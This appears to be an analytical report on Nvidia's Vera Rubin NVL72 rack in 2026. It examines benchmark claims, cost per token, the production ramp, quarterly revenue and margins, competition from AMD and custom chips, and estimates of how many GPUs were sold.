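The choice of model probably worked against Vera Rubin. DeepSeek-R1 is small by 2026 standards, and the new rack's faster memory should help more with models of several trillion parameters. Short, single questions also use that memory less than long AI agent sessions do.

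### One rack against one megawatt

A Vera Rubin rack also uses more electricity than a GB200 or GB300 rack, so its gain per megawatt is smaller than its gain per rack. The middle of SemiAnalysis's estimates is about 200 kilowatts for Vera Rubin and 130 for the older racks, a ratio of 1.54. Dividing a gain per rack by 1.54 gives the approximate gain per megawatt.

CoreWeave's tenfold gain per megawatt therefore means that one Vera Rubin rack produced about 15 times as many tokens per second as a GB200 rack. At 200 kilowatts per rack, the chart's 800,000 tokens per second per megawatt come to 160,000 tokens per second, enough for about 1,070 users at 150 tokens per second each. The GB200 rack would produce 10,400, enough for about 70 users. These figures are rough because the chart's power also includes cooling and other overhead.

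### How 2.3 times the compute can produce ten times the tokens

On 1 December Buck wrote that Amazon's new Vera Rubin systems had 2.3 times the GPU compute of its GB300 systems. In the same post, he reported that Amazon's language model Ergo had gained tenfold over the GB300 "with high interactivity" in Nvidia's first tests. The 2.3 figure is the ratio of how much arithmetic the GPUs can do, while the tenfold gain depends on how many tokens they produce when users want fast answers.

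The choice of the GB200 as the baseline is one of several causes of CoreWeave's result. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 in 4-bit arithmetic, not 2.3 times.

CoreWeave used the NVFP4 number format on both racks, so the choice of format didn't contribute to the factor of 3.5. Rubin is faster at NVFP4, but that factor already includes this gain. The test apparently didn't use sparsity, the feature behind Nvidia's figure of 50 petaflops per GPU. Rubin also supports a new format, not used in this test, that stores parameters in about three bits each. Ibarra and colleagues calculated that it would shrink Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from about 1,490 to 1,090 gigabytes, which could speed up later tests.

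Memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model can generate an answer, is 2.4 times that of either older rack.

NVLink is about 1.7 times as fast, which helps with mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1. Rubin also needs fewer back-and-forth messages per transfer, so small transfers finish sooner.

These hardware gains don't multiply, because each one speeds up a different part of the work. Even if every part ran 3.5 times as fast, a rack at full capacity would produce only 3.5 times as many tokens, or 2.3 times as many per megawatt. The rest of the tenfold gain has to come from software and the choice of response speed.

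A GB200 result from 2025 is a weak baseline for judging Vera Rubin, because software has since made the older racks much faster. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026) reported that the GB200's throughput per megawatt had more than quadrupled in three months. In MLPerf, an industry-wide set of speed tests, Nvidia listed 2,327 tokens per second per GPU for the GB200 on DeepSeek-R1 in September 2025. A year later, Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists a result that works out to 5,550 in the same test. The GB300 improved by up to 2.7 times in six months, according to Nvidia (2026).

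Vera Rubin's software should also improve, but it started out more mature than Blackwell's did. Programmers had to rewrite their most important GPU routines when Blackwell replaced Hopper. Rubin can run the Blackwell routines unchanged, although they need further tuning to get the most out of the new chip.

### Why the response speed matters so much

A rack serves many users at once and produces the next token for all of them together. Some of the work, such as reading shared parameters from memory and waiting for messages between GPUs, takes about the same time regardless of the number of users. The rest takes longer with each additional user. If users want faster answers, the rack has less time for each token, and the fixed work takes up a larger share of that time.

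As a simplified example, suppose the fixed work takes 6 milliseconds per token on the old rack, and the new rack does everything 2.4 times as fast.

At 50 tokens per second, each token has to be ready in 20 milliseconds. The old rack spends 6 milliseconds of that on fixed work, which leaves 14 for work on individual users. The new rack finishes the fixed work in 2.5 milliseconds, which leaves 17.5, and it does the work for each user 2.4 times as fast. It can therefore serve 17.5 ÷ 14 × 2.4 = 3 times as many users.

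At 150 tokens per second, each token must be generated within 6.67 milliseconds. The old rack has only 0.67 milliseconds left, while the new one has 4.17. The new rack can therefore serve 4.17 ÷ 0.67 × 2.4 = 15 times as many users, although its hardware is only 2.4 times as fast. Per megawatt, it can serve about ten times as many users at this speed, compared with about twice as many at the slower speed.

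The 6 milliseconds are made up, and they produce a ratio close to CoreWeave's only because the example places the old rack just below its limit. On real racks, engineers can divide the model among the GPUs differently for each speed, and many systems guess several tokens at a time and then check them together. But real measurements also show the older racks losing throughput sooner as the required speed rises.

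### The gain at different response speeds

SemiAnalysis compared CoreWeave's Vera Rubin results with its own July 2026 measurements of the older racks, made with its open benchmark suite, InferenceX. The table also includes the 2025 results that CoreWeave had used.

| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per megawatt, compared with GB200 on 2025 software | Tokens per megawatt, compared with GB300 on July 2026 software |
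|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Under 3 times at the slowest speeds | About 2 times |
| 150 | About 10 times | Between 2 and 4 times |
| 200 | About 6 times | About 4 times |
| 300 | GB200 can't reach this speed | 5.4 times |
| 350 | GB200 can't reach this speed | GB300 can't reach this speed |

Nvidia and CoreWeave based their claim on a chart that highlights 150 tokens per second, where the gain over the old GB200 results is largest. The gain over a GB300 with current software is about twofold at ordinary speeds and fourfold at 200 tokens per second.

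The 5.4-fold gain at 300 tokens per second is less meaningful because the GB300 can barely reach that speed. The introduction to the SemiAnalysis article describes it as a gain over a current GB200, but that seems to be a mistake, since the GB200 only reaches about 250 tokens per second.

On the new rack too, total output falls when each user gets faster answers. Vera Rubin produced about 800,000 tokens per second per megawatt when each user received 150 tokens per second. Output fell by about seven-eighths, to 96,446, at 300 tokens per second per user, and to 70,703 at 350.

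Ibarra and colleagues assumed the same cooling overhead for all the racks. This may slightly understate Vera Rubin's advantage, since some data centers can run it without chillers.

### Cost per token

Cost per token depends on the price of the hardware as well as its speed. Ibarra and colleagues estimated that owning and running one GPU costs $3.57 an hour for Vera Rubin, $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. These are an operator's costs, not rental prices.

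A Rubin GPU costs 1.94 times as much per hour as one in the GB200, so it has to produce about 19 times as many tokens to cut the cost per token to a tenth. In CoreWeave's test it produced about 15 times as many, which cuts the cost per token to about an eighth. SemiAnalysis found the same ratio at 150 tokens per second.

Nvidia's claim of a tenth of the cost could still be right for Kimi K2 Thinking, since the two tests used different models and prompt lengths. But the saving is much smaller against a GB200 with current software. SemiAnalysis found that the GB200 cost about 1.5 times as much per token as Vera Rubin at up to 100 tokens per second, and three times as much between 200 and 250. At 350 tokens per second, a speed the older racks don't match, a million output tokens cost $4.18 on Vera Rubin.

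### MLPerf inference results

The consortium MLCommons runs the MLPerf benchmarks, for which companies test their own systems under common rules and submit the results for review. Nvidia entered Vera Rubin in the September 2026 inference round as a "preview", a category for systems not yet on general sale.

The table shows the DeepSeek-R1 results per GPU because the number of racks sometimes differed between tests. The last column uses the estimated rack power because Nvidia's tables don't list rack power.

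| Test | Minimum speed for each user | Vera Rubin, tokens per second per GPU | GB300, tokens per second per GPU | Gain per GPU | Approximate gain per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | None | 16,435 | 9,393 | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| Server | 12.5 tokens per second | 16,332 | 7,042 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Interactive | 67 tokens per second | 9,066 | 3,612 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |

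The GB300 results in the first two rows come from four racks with 288 GPUs in total, and all the others come from one rack. This should make little difference, because the four racks together were 99% as efficient as one, according to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*.

The gain of "up to 3.7x" that Nvidia advertises from this round comes from the interactive test of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images as well as text. In the offline and server tests of the same model, the gains were only 1.8x and 1.9x.

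Even the interactive DeepSeek-R1 test requires less than half the speed CoreWeave used in July, so its result is compatible with CoreWeave's. The test result is also close to the twofold gain per megawatt that SemiAnalysis found at speeds below 100. For a service that doesn't need very fast answers, these figures are a better guide than Nvidia's tenfold figure.

### Larger gains for AI agents

AI agents put different demands on a rack than single questions do, because an agent works through many steps and each one adds to the text the model has to process. Nvidia (2026) reports that in 230 recorded sessions, the typical length of this text grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

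SemiAnalysis released a test of this kind, called AgentX, on 24 August. It replays recorded coding sessions of up to a million tokens, including calls to other programs and the smaller agents that the main agent starts. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that a system can reuse earlier calculations for more than 95% of the input. The system therefore has to store and move a lot of data, so the speed of its memory and connections matters more than in a short conversation.

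On the same day, Nvidia published its own AgentX results for Vera Rubin. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reported that Vera Rubin running DeepSeek V4 Pro had up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 and up to 35 times lower cost per token. Nvidia called these "preview results" in its technical post. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them, and its own first AgentX release did not include Rubin.

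A 30-fold gain per megawatt would mean about 46 times as many tokens from one rack. The GPUs' arithmetic, memory bandwidth and NVLink are each at most 2.4 times as fast as in the GB300, so the hardware alone can't explain the gain. The GB300 was probably close to its limit at the speed Nvidia chose, as in the simplified example above, and Nvidia may also have tuned Vera Rubin's software better for this model.

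The MLPerf Endpoints test from November is easier to examine, because Nvidia published the details of both runs. It measures how well a system serves agents that write code or follow business procedures, and it checks that they still call the right tools. The table shows the Kimi K3 results that Nvidia used to claim "over 10x" the throughput per kilowatt.

| Kimi K3 on MLPerf Endpoints | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
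|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at the same time | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Wait for the first token (90% of requests were faster) | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Power | 100.9 kilowatts | 60 kilowatts |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

When both systems had to give each user at least 50 tokens per second, Vera Rubin produced 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300 and 28 times as many per GPU. To reach that speed, the GB300 handled only one request per GPU, compared with 32 on Vera Rubin, so it was again running under very unfavorable conditions. The GB300 also answered slightly faster than required and started its answers sooner, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it.

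The power figures seem to favor the GB300, however. At 60 kilowatts for 48 GPUs, a full rack of 72 GPUs would use 90 kilowatts, well below the usual estimate of 120 to 140. With the rack estimates instead, the gain per megawatt would be about 18-fold, so Nvidia's claim does not result from generous assumptions about power.

MLCommons had verified the GB300 result by November, but the Vera Rubin result was still provisional. According to an AI-written summary on Nvidia's page, the gain is five to ten times across the three models in the test.

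Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, also wrote that Vera Rubin led in two independent tests, AgentX and AgentPerf, the latter from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Koparkar gave no figures for either, so it is unclear whether the 30-fold gain held up when SemiAnalysis reviewed it.

The Vera CPUs may add to the gain for agents, but Nvidia's August results did not yet include the work they do. Nvidia reported in July that the cloud company DeepInfra had tested the CPU separately and found that it could run up to 1.6 times as many agents at once as competing CPUs. DeepInfra had early access to the hardware through Nvidia but designed the test itself.

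### Training is up to twice as fast as on the GB300

The gains in training are smaller. In the MLPerf training round of November 2026, Vera Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the GB300 with the same number of GPUs, according to Nvidia (2026). The test measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy, so it is much shorter than a real training run.

The largest gain was for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. With 1,024 GPUs, Vera Rubin finished in 4.14 minutes and the GB300 in 8.03. The smallest gains, 1.4 times, were for a recommendation system and for reinforcement learning with a Qwen model.

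These results don't confirm Nvidia's claim that Vera Rubin needs only a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200. In June, the GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 in the same kind of test. Even if the largest gains from both rounds applied to the same model, Vera Rubin would be only 3.2 times as fast as the GB200. However, the model in Nvidia's example has 15 times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3. A model that large needs more communication between GPUs, so the new rack's advantage could be greater, but nobody has published a test at that size.

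Little of a training speedup may remain after accounting for power. Using the rack estimates, a twofold speedup shrinks to about 1.3 times per megawatt, and a 1.4-fold speedup disappears completely. The GPUs' lower power setting would improve these ratios.

Vera Rubin scaled well across many racks. When Nvidia increased the number of GPUs from 256 to 1,024, the time for the DeepSeek-V3 test fell from about 16 minutes to four, which is 97% of the ideal fourfold speedup. Nvidia's fastest run of that test used older hardware, with 10,240 GB300 GPUs.

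### The 3,400 tokens per second with Groq 3 LPX

Nvidia announced an even higher speed in August, but for a larger system that combined the Vera Rubin NVL72 with Groq 3 LPX, a separate rack that can hold 256 chips built to produce answers quickly. The Rubin GPUs process the long prompt, and the Groq chips then help generate the answer.

This combination produced 3,400 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model, and a context of 100,000 tokens. The figure comes from Nvidia, which attributed the test to Artificial Analysis (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference*). Nvidia said the nearest competing system was a quarter as fast.

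The figure almost certainly describes the speed of a single answer, which is what Artificial Analysis usually measures. It can't be compared with the 800,000 tokens per second per megawatt in CoreWeave's test, which is the combined output for many users. It also doesn't apply to customers who rent only the NVL72, because the additional hardware exists mainly to speed up individual answers.

Nvidia also projects that adding LPX can raise throughput per megawatt by up to 35 times for models with trillions of parameters. This is separate from its August claim that the NVL72 without LPX has a 35 times lower cost per token than the GB300. Nvidia had earlier claimed that the GB300's cost per token was up to 35 times lower than Hopper's.

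## How fast production grew and what it earned Nvidia

Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin in August 2026. The system brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, a little under a fifth of the company's data center revenue.

Revenue is the best public measure of how much Nvidia delivered. The company gave no shipment count or average system price with its results, as Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*. Its list of clouds with running racks is of little use as a measure because it hardly changed while sales rose sharply. In August, Verdict reported that the list included CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. The November results, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), listed the same five and added SpaceX's AI division, where racks would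 soon come online.

### Shipments began about a month before fall

In the spring there were rumors that Nvidia was changing Vera Rubin's design and specifications, much like those before Blackwell's launch. Taiwan's Economic Daily, citing industry sources, then reported that Nvidia and its manufacturers had settled on the final version, that trial production would begin in June, and that the first shipments would go to Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle from July. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Squashes Vera Rubin Rumors, First Shipments Rolling Out In July*, took the report as a sign that the rumors were wrong or out of date.

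The Taiwanese schedule was roughly right, except about Amazon, which received its first Rubin GPU only on 27 August. Ian Buck told reporters at Nvidia's headquarters in July that systems were shipping, and several cloud providers had racks running by then, but these were still early units. On 26 August, Colette Kress told investors that production shipments had begun "earlier this month", according to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* also dates the first revenue shipments of complete racks to August, after Nvidia had started to increase component production in the spring.

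Nvidia had said on 31 May that production shipments would begin in the fall, so they started about a month early. This also explains why Microsoft, apparently using "production" in the same sense as Nvidia, dated the first production systems in its data centers to August.

Mujtaba was therefore right about the timing but perhaps not about the specifications, because Nvidia has since lowered the rack's published memory and NVLink speeds. The slower memory may have helped Nvidia keep to its schedule, since suppliers had been struggling to reach the original speed and more of their output would meet a lower target.

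Another rumor, in July, was that the later Kyber NVL144 racks would slip from 2027 to 2028. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Jensen Huang had promised large volumes of the current system but had not addressed the rumored delay. Kyber is a different rack from the one Nvidia first called the NVL144, so a delay to it would not affect the systems that clouds received in 2026.

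Nvidia's wording about production remained inconsistent after shipments began. In its August results, Nvidia quoted Huang saying that Vera Rubin was "now in full production", while Verdict reported from the same results that the system was "ramping into full production".

### Memory was the clearest bottleneck

Production started on time, but Nvidia couldn't make as much as its customers wanted. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts would allow revenue to double in fiscal 2028, the year ending in January 2028. Nvidia expected growth of only about 70% because supply was limited, and expected the shortage to last at least until the end of that fiscal year. When Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley asked what the key constraint was, Huang did not single out one part.

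The Economic Daily reported that TSMC began mass-producing the Vera Rubin chips on its 3-nanometer process early in 2026. There is no sign that a shortage of finished chips delayed the first racks. Nvidia's inventory had reached $32 billion by the end of its second quarter in July, which Kress attributed to preparations for the launch. Nvidia evidently had a large stock of parts and products before production shipments began.

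**Packaging and substrates.** Packaging joins the GPU's dies and memory stacks into one unit, which sits on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board. In its third quarter, Nvidia announced plans to expand manufacturing with six suppliers. Amkor and Siliconware Precision package chips, King Yuan tests them, and Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics make substrates. These steps were probably short of capacity, since Nvidia would otherwise have had little reason to expand them. But the plans are for future growth and don't show that packaging delayed the racks Nvidia shipped in 2026.

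**Memory.** HBM4 had to pass Nvidia's tests before it could go into a Rubin GPU. At least one of the three suppliers must have passed by August, since the GPU cannot ship without HBM4. Nvidia then had to deal with the price. Kress spoke of "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027. Nvidia was working with all three suppliers to increase capacity. Kress argued that the AI boom was partly responsible for the shortage, so the demand that raised Nvidia's costs also raised its sales.

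**Rack assembly.** The Economic Daily reported that Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron would increase rack production in the second half of the year. Nvidia's count of more than 350 factories doesn't measure their output, but Huang's claim in March that the supply chain could build thousands of racks a week can be roughly checked against revenue. Nvidia puts its potential revenue from Vera Rubin at about $40 billion per gigawatt of data center capacity, so $20 billion corresponds to half a gigawatt, or very roughly 2,500 racks at 200 kilowatts each. That is about 200 a week over the 12 weeks or so after shipments began. Production was still growing then, so this doesn't prove Huang wrong, but Nvidia was clearly far from the rate he had described. If the factories did have that capacity, a shortage of parts or of finished data centers must have been the limit.

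**Data centers.** Huang said that customers often had to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. In November, Nvidia told investors that it gave priority to customers whose sites and funding were ready, according to an abridged translation of the call published by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press. This rule makes sense only if some customers would otherwise receive racks they couldn't yet install.

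Kerravala (2026) reported in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that once hyperscalers had the racks, they brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for Grace Blackwell. "Production" probably includes the companies' own work, since Microsoft received production systems in August but offered customers only a preview in November.

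### Nearly $20 billion in the first quarter of volume sales

Kress forecast in August that Vera Rubin would make up about 20% of data center revenue in the third quarter. She did not give a dollar amount, but Tom's Hardware estimated it at $19.9 billion. That is 20% of $99.4 billion, the data center revenue Nvidia would have if data centers made up 92% of its $108 billion total revenue forecast, as Tom's Hardware assumed.

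The result was almost exactly that. On the November earnings call, Kress put Vera Rubin's revenue at nearly $20 billion, according to Cailian Press. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) rounded this up to $20 billion.

The table gives Nvidia's figures in billions of dollars. Nvidia reports AI clouds, industry and enterprises as one segment, which also includes sales to governments and to AI developers that build their own data centers.

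| | Second quarter, to 26 July | Third quarter, to 25 October | Fourth quarter forecast, to 31 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 96.2 | 115.8 | 130, plus or minus 3% |
| Data center revenue | 89.0 | 107.6 | Not in the forecast |
| of which hyperscalers | 49 | 60 | Not in the forecast |
| of which AI clouds, industry and enterprises | 40 | 47 | Not in the forecast |
| Vera Rubin revenue | Before production shipments | Nearly 20 | Not in the forecast |
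| Gross margin | 75.0% | 74.8% | 71–72% |
| Weeks in the quarter | 13 | 13 | 14 |

Vera Rubin accounts for the whole $18.6 billion increase in data center revenue from the second quarter to the third. The new system brought in slightly more than that, while sales of all other data center products fell by about a billion dollars, to roughly $88 billion.

Nvidia had expected revenue from its older systems and other data center products to drop much more. Its August forecast implied about $79 billion for them, $9 billion less than they earned. That extra revenue is why Nvidia beat its forecast, since Vera Rubin only matched expectations. Vera Rubin's share of data center revenue was just under 19%, slightly below the forecast 20%, because the total was larger than expected.

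The hyperscalers also bought more than Nvidia had predicted. Nvidia's revenue from them rose by 23% in the third quarter, compared with 18% for the other segment. Kress had expected the other segment to provide most of that quarter's growth, and hyperscaler growth to speed up again in the fourth as the supply of Vera Rubin improved. She attributed the hyperscaler growth to both Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell, so it is unclear how many of the new racks each group received. The November results also list general availability of the NVL72 at Oracle among the period's announcements, so Oracle had announced open sales by 17 November. They list Google's A5X in the same way, but this may refer to the October announcement that it would open in November.

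The $20 billion is only a rough guide to the number of racks in use. Kress gave the figure for the whole Rubin platform, which can include network equipment and smaller servers as well as the NVL72. Nvidia also sells to server makers, so it can record revenue before a finished rack reaches a data center. Something like this probably happened with Blackwell, which was already earning billions in the quarter that ended in January 2025, while Nvidia's Taiwanese partners said GB200 rack shipments started at the end of March.

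In August, Kress also said that Nvidia saw demand for about $20 billion of server CPUs. That estimate covers demand for CPUs alone and is separate from the $20 billion figure for Vera Rubin's third-quarter sales.

### A bigger start than Blackwell's, but a smaller share

Nvidia calls the Vera Rubin ramp the fastest product ramp in its history, which is correct in dollars. Kress also called Blackwell's ramp the fastest when she reported that Blackwell had earned $11.0 billion in its first quarter of volume sales, from late October 2024 to January 2025.

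| | Blackwell, quarter to January 2025 | Vera Rubin, quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the new generation | $11.0 billion | Nearly $20 billion |
| Total data center revenue | $35.6 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Share from the new generation | 31% | Just under 19% |
| Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt | About $25 billion | About $40 billion |
| Approximate capacity sold | 0.44 gigawatts | 0.5 gigawatts |

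Blackwell's share of Nvidia's business grew much faster at first than Vera Rubin's did. Nvidia had tripled in size by the time Vera Rubin arrived, so the new system had to earn far more to reach the same share.

Price explains much of the difference in dollars. Nvidia earns up to 60% more from a gigawatt of Vera Rubin than from a gigawatt of Blackwell, partly because it supplies more of the equipment. After adjusting for this, the two generations started at nearly the same pace, as the last row shows. The calculation is rough because the $40 billion includes extras such as the Groq racks, which most customers won't buy, so half a gigawatt is probably too low for Vera Rubin. The Blackwell quarter also included many eight-GPU servers, which have a different price per gigawatt from the racks. Even so, the number of systems contributed less to the record than Nvidia's description suggests.

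In the SemiAnalysis comparison, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin produces about twice as much output as a gigawatt of Blackwell GB300 systems at ordinary response speeds. Customers pay up to 60% more per gigawatt for it.

Blackwell did better in its second quarter than in its first, reaching nearly 70% of Nvidia's data center computing revenue, or about $24 billion. If Vera Rubin grew at the same rate, it would earn more than $40 billion in the quarter to January 2027. Nvidia has forecast only about $14 billion of additional revenue in total, so sales of older systems would have to fall by several billion dollars.

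### Why the gross margin is about to fall

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8% in the third quarter, down from 75.0% in the second, according to the company. Nvidia had forecast 74% and, in the translated call, attributed the better result to the mix of products. This fits the sales figures, because Nvidia sold more of its established systems than it had planned, and a new product usually costs more to make at first.

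Nvidia forecasts a larger drop in gross margin for the fourth quarter, from 74.8% to between 71 and 72%. Kress expects that to be the low point, and Nvidia forecasts 72 to 73% for fiscal 2028. On revenue of $130 billion, a margin of 71.5% instead of 74.8% would cost Nvidia about $4.3 billion. Gross profit would still rise from about $87 billion to $93 billion, because revenue is growing faster than the margin is shrinking.

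Kress blamed memory prices, which affect Vera Rubin especially because memory makes up so much of a rack's cost. The price rises also make Digital Citizen's report of a cut in CPU memory more plausible.

Nvidia is passing some of the cost on through price increases that take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which begins in February 2027. The increases did not contribute to the first $20 billion, but some of the 70% growth that Nvidia forecast must come from them. When Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein asked on the August call how much of the following year's growth would come from pricing, Huang talked about demand and the higher revenue per gigawatt but gave no figure for the price increases.

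In November, Nvidia said that it charged all customers the same prices. It would not rule out changing its prices in response to competition.

### The $130 billion forecast includes an extra week

Nvidia forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $130 billion, above the $125.1 billion analysts had expected (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). This is 12% more than in the third quarter, but the fourth quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Revenue per week would rise by about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion, after growing by 20% in the third quarter.

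Nvidia's forecast may be too low. It had forecast revenue of $108 billion for the third quarter and reported $115.8 billion, 7% more. If it beats its fourth-quarter forecast by a similar margin, revenue would reach $139 billion and average weekly revenue would grow about 12%, still more slowly than in the third quarter, when Vera Rubin arrived.

The forecast assumes no revenue from selling data center processors to China. Nvidia issued it five days after Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November. His departure could not have affected third-quarter results because the quarter had already ended. Kress, now interim chief executive as well as finance chief, raised the growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%.

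The increase is larger than five percentage points alone would produce, because Nvidia also expects more revenue in fiscal 2027, the base year for the percentage. The Next Web reported in July that analysts projected about $393 billion for that year. The second and third quarters plus the new forecast add up to $342 billion. Data center revenue in the first quarter was about $75 billion, judging by the 18% growth Nvidia reported for the second, so the full year should come to at least $417 billion. Growth of 75% would bring that to more than $700 billion in fiscal 2028.

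### $390 billion of orders to suppliers

To produce that much, Nvidia has to reserve chips, memory and manufacturing capacity long before it sells the finished systems. Its purchase commitments had reached $390 billion by the third quarter. All the products it sold that quarter cost about $29 billion to make, so the commitments would cover more than three years of production at that rate. At the rate Nvidia forecasts for fiscal 2028, they would cover about two years.

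Kress said in August that the largest part of Nvidia's supply commitments fell in the first three years. She called them "essential" for increasing production of Vera Rubin and said they were one reason Nvidia could forecast a full year ahead, which it had not done before. Kerravala reported that Nvidia's supply agreements now run to the end of the decade. Vera Rubin's successors will use some of this capacity, since Nvidia plans to launch Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and the next generation, Feynman, in 2028.

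The commitments make a shortage less likely, but if customers cut their orders, Nvidia would still owe its suppliers for much of what it has reserved. Demand showed no sign of falling in 2026. Kress said in November that rental prices were rising even for older GPUs, with the price of the B300, a Blackwell product, up more than 60% since launch. Customers renewing long contracts for Hopper GPUs paid up to twice the original price.

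However, some of the demand depends on Nvidia's own money. The company had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers by August, and it guarantees some customers' obligations so that they can borrow and build. The guarantees came to $118 billion in November. Kress expected developers that need this kind of support to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business in fiscal 2028. She acknowledged that some people would call it "circular financing", because Nvidia helps fund purchases of its own products. She argued that the developers' customers were real and growing, and that Nvidia could redeploy the hardware to someone else if a developer failed. Redeployment would work well after a single failure, but much less well if demand for AI computing fell everywhere at once.

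### Competition from AMD and customers' own chips

Nvidia's largest customers are also its competitors. Google rents out its TPUs, and Amazon has its own AI chip, Trainium. On the August call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were also designing their own chips, even as Nvidia invested heavily in both companies. OpenAI had just presented a chip called Jalapeño and claimed it was better than Blackwell.

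AMD's Helios rack is the most direct alternative to the NVL72. It also has 72 GPUs, each with 432 gigabytes of HBM4, 50% more than a Rubin GPU. In October 2025, AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with six gigawatts of GPUs, with the first gigawatt due to start arriving in the second half of 2026. The same month, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's TPUs. These agreements show that the biggest buyers don't want to depend on one supplier, though contracts for future capacity don't guarantee working racks.

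Investors seemed to take the competition seriously. By the time of Buck's July briefing, Nvidia's shares had risen 9% in 2026, while an index of chip companies had risen 66% and AMD's shares had more than doubled, according to The Next Web. At the briefing, Nvidia compared itself with AMD only on CPUs, claiming that Vera ran Python programs nearly twice as fast as AMD's Turin. Nvidia chose that test, which did not measure the performance of Helios.

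Huang told Arya that many custom chips only do inference, for one cloud or one service, while Nvidia's systems handle everything from preparing data to running agents and are available in every cloud. Huang estimates the full cost of a gigawatt of data center at $60 billion, and a buyer who spends that much wants to be able to use it for whatever work comes next. This is a good argument for a company whose needs may change, but a weaker one for a company like Google, which has enough steady work to keep a specialized chip busy and also trains its models on TPUs.

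Earlier in the call, Huang had also said that governments, AI clouds, startups and ordinary companies, which never design chips, made up about half of Nvidia's business and wanted a complete system. Estrada (2026) reported that Nvidia's CFO also said about half of its data center business came from customers beyond the hyperscalers. The actual share was 45% in the second quarter and 44% in the third.

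Nvidia could also lose some of that revenue to custom chips. Kress said in the same call that hyperscalers were renting capacity from AI clouds to supplement their own. In November she attributed part of the segment's growth to leading AI developers building their own data centers. So some of the final users design rival chips themselves, and they could later move that work to their own hardware.

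Amazon and OpenAI are evidently adding other chips alongside their Nvidia systems, not replacing those systems. Amazon has its own Trainium chips but plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and July 2028. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments for Nvidia hardware total about 12 gigawatts, twice the size of its AMD agreement.

Nvidia is also trying to earn money from custom chips. It has extended its partnership with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek so that customers can connect their own processors inside Nvidia's racks over NVLink. Nvidia would lose the GPU sale but could still sell much of the equipment around it.

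Nvidia's 2026 results don't show how much competition will cost it, because the company sells everything it can make. If a customer chooses AMD or a TPU instead, another buyer usually takes the rack. Competition would show first in Nvidia's prices, which are going up in February.

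## What the rollout added to computing power for frontier AI

Nvidia sold roughly 160,000 to 210,000 Rubin GPUs, possibly more, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. They made up 3 or 4% of all AI computing power sold worldwide up to then, and probably fewer than half were running. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, received only part of this capacity, mostly through cloud providers. All these figures are estimates.

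### From $20 billion to racks, GPUs and megawatts

Dividing Nvidia's Vera Rubin revenue for the quarter, nearly $20 billion, by the price of a rack gives a rough number of racks, but the published prices differ by up to 30%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reported an estimate of $7.8 million from the bank Morgan Stanley, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack. In late March, one of the site's sources had estimated about $7 million for the new rack. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* put the price at up to $8.8 million. Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, reported the highest estimate, up to $9.1 million, from the financial firm Bernstein.

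Bernstein's figure is probably too high for racks sold in 2026 because Bernstein assumes a 2027 price of $53 per gigabyte for the GPUs' HBM4 memory. At about $16.60 per gigabyte, Bernstein's estimate comes close to Morgan Stanley's. For the rack's 20.7 terabytes of HBM4, the difference between the two memory prices comes to about $750,000, more than half of the gap between the two estimates.

| Step | Low result | High result |
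|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin revenue | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Price per rack | $9.1 million | $7 million |
| Racks (revenue ÷ price) | 2,200 | 2,860 |
| GPUs (racks × 72) | 158,000 | 206,000 |
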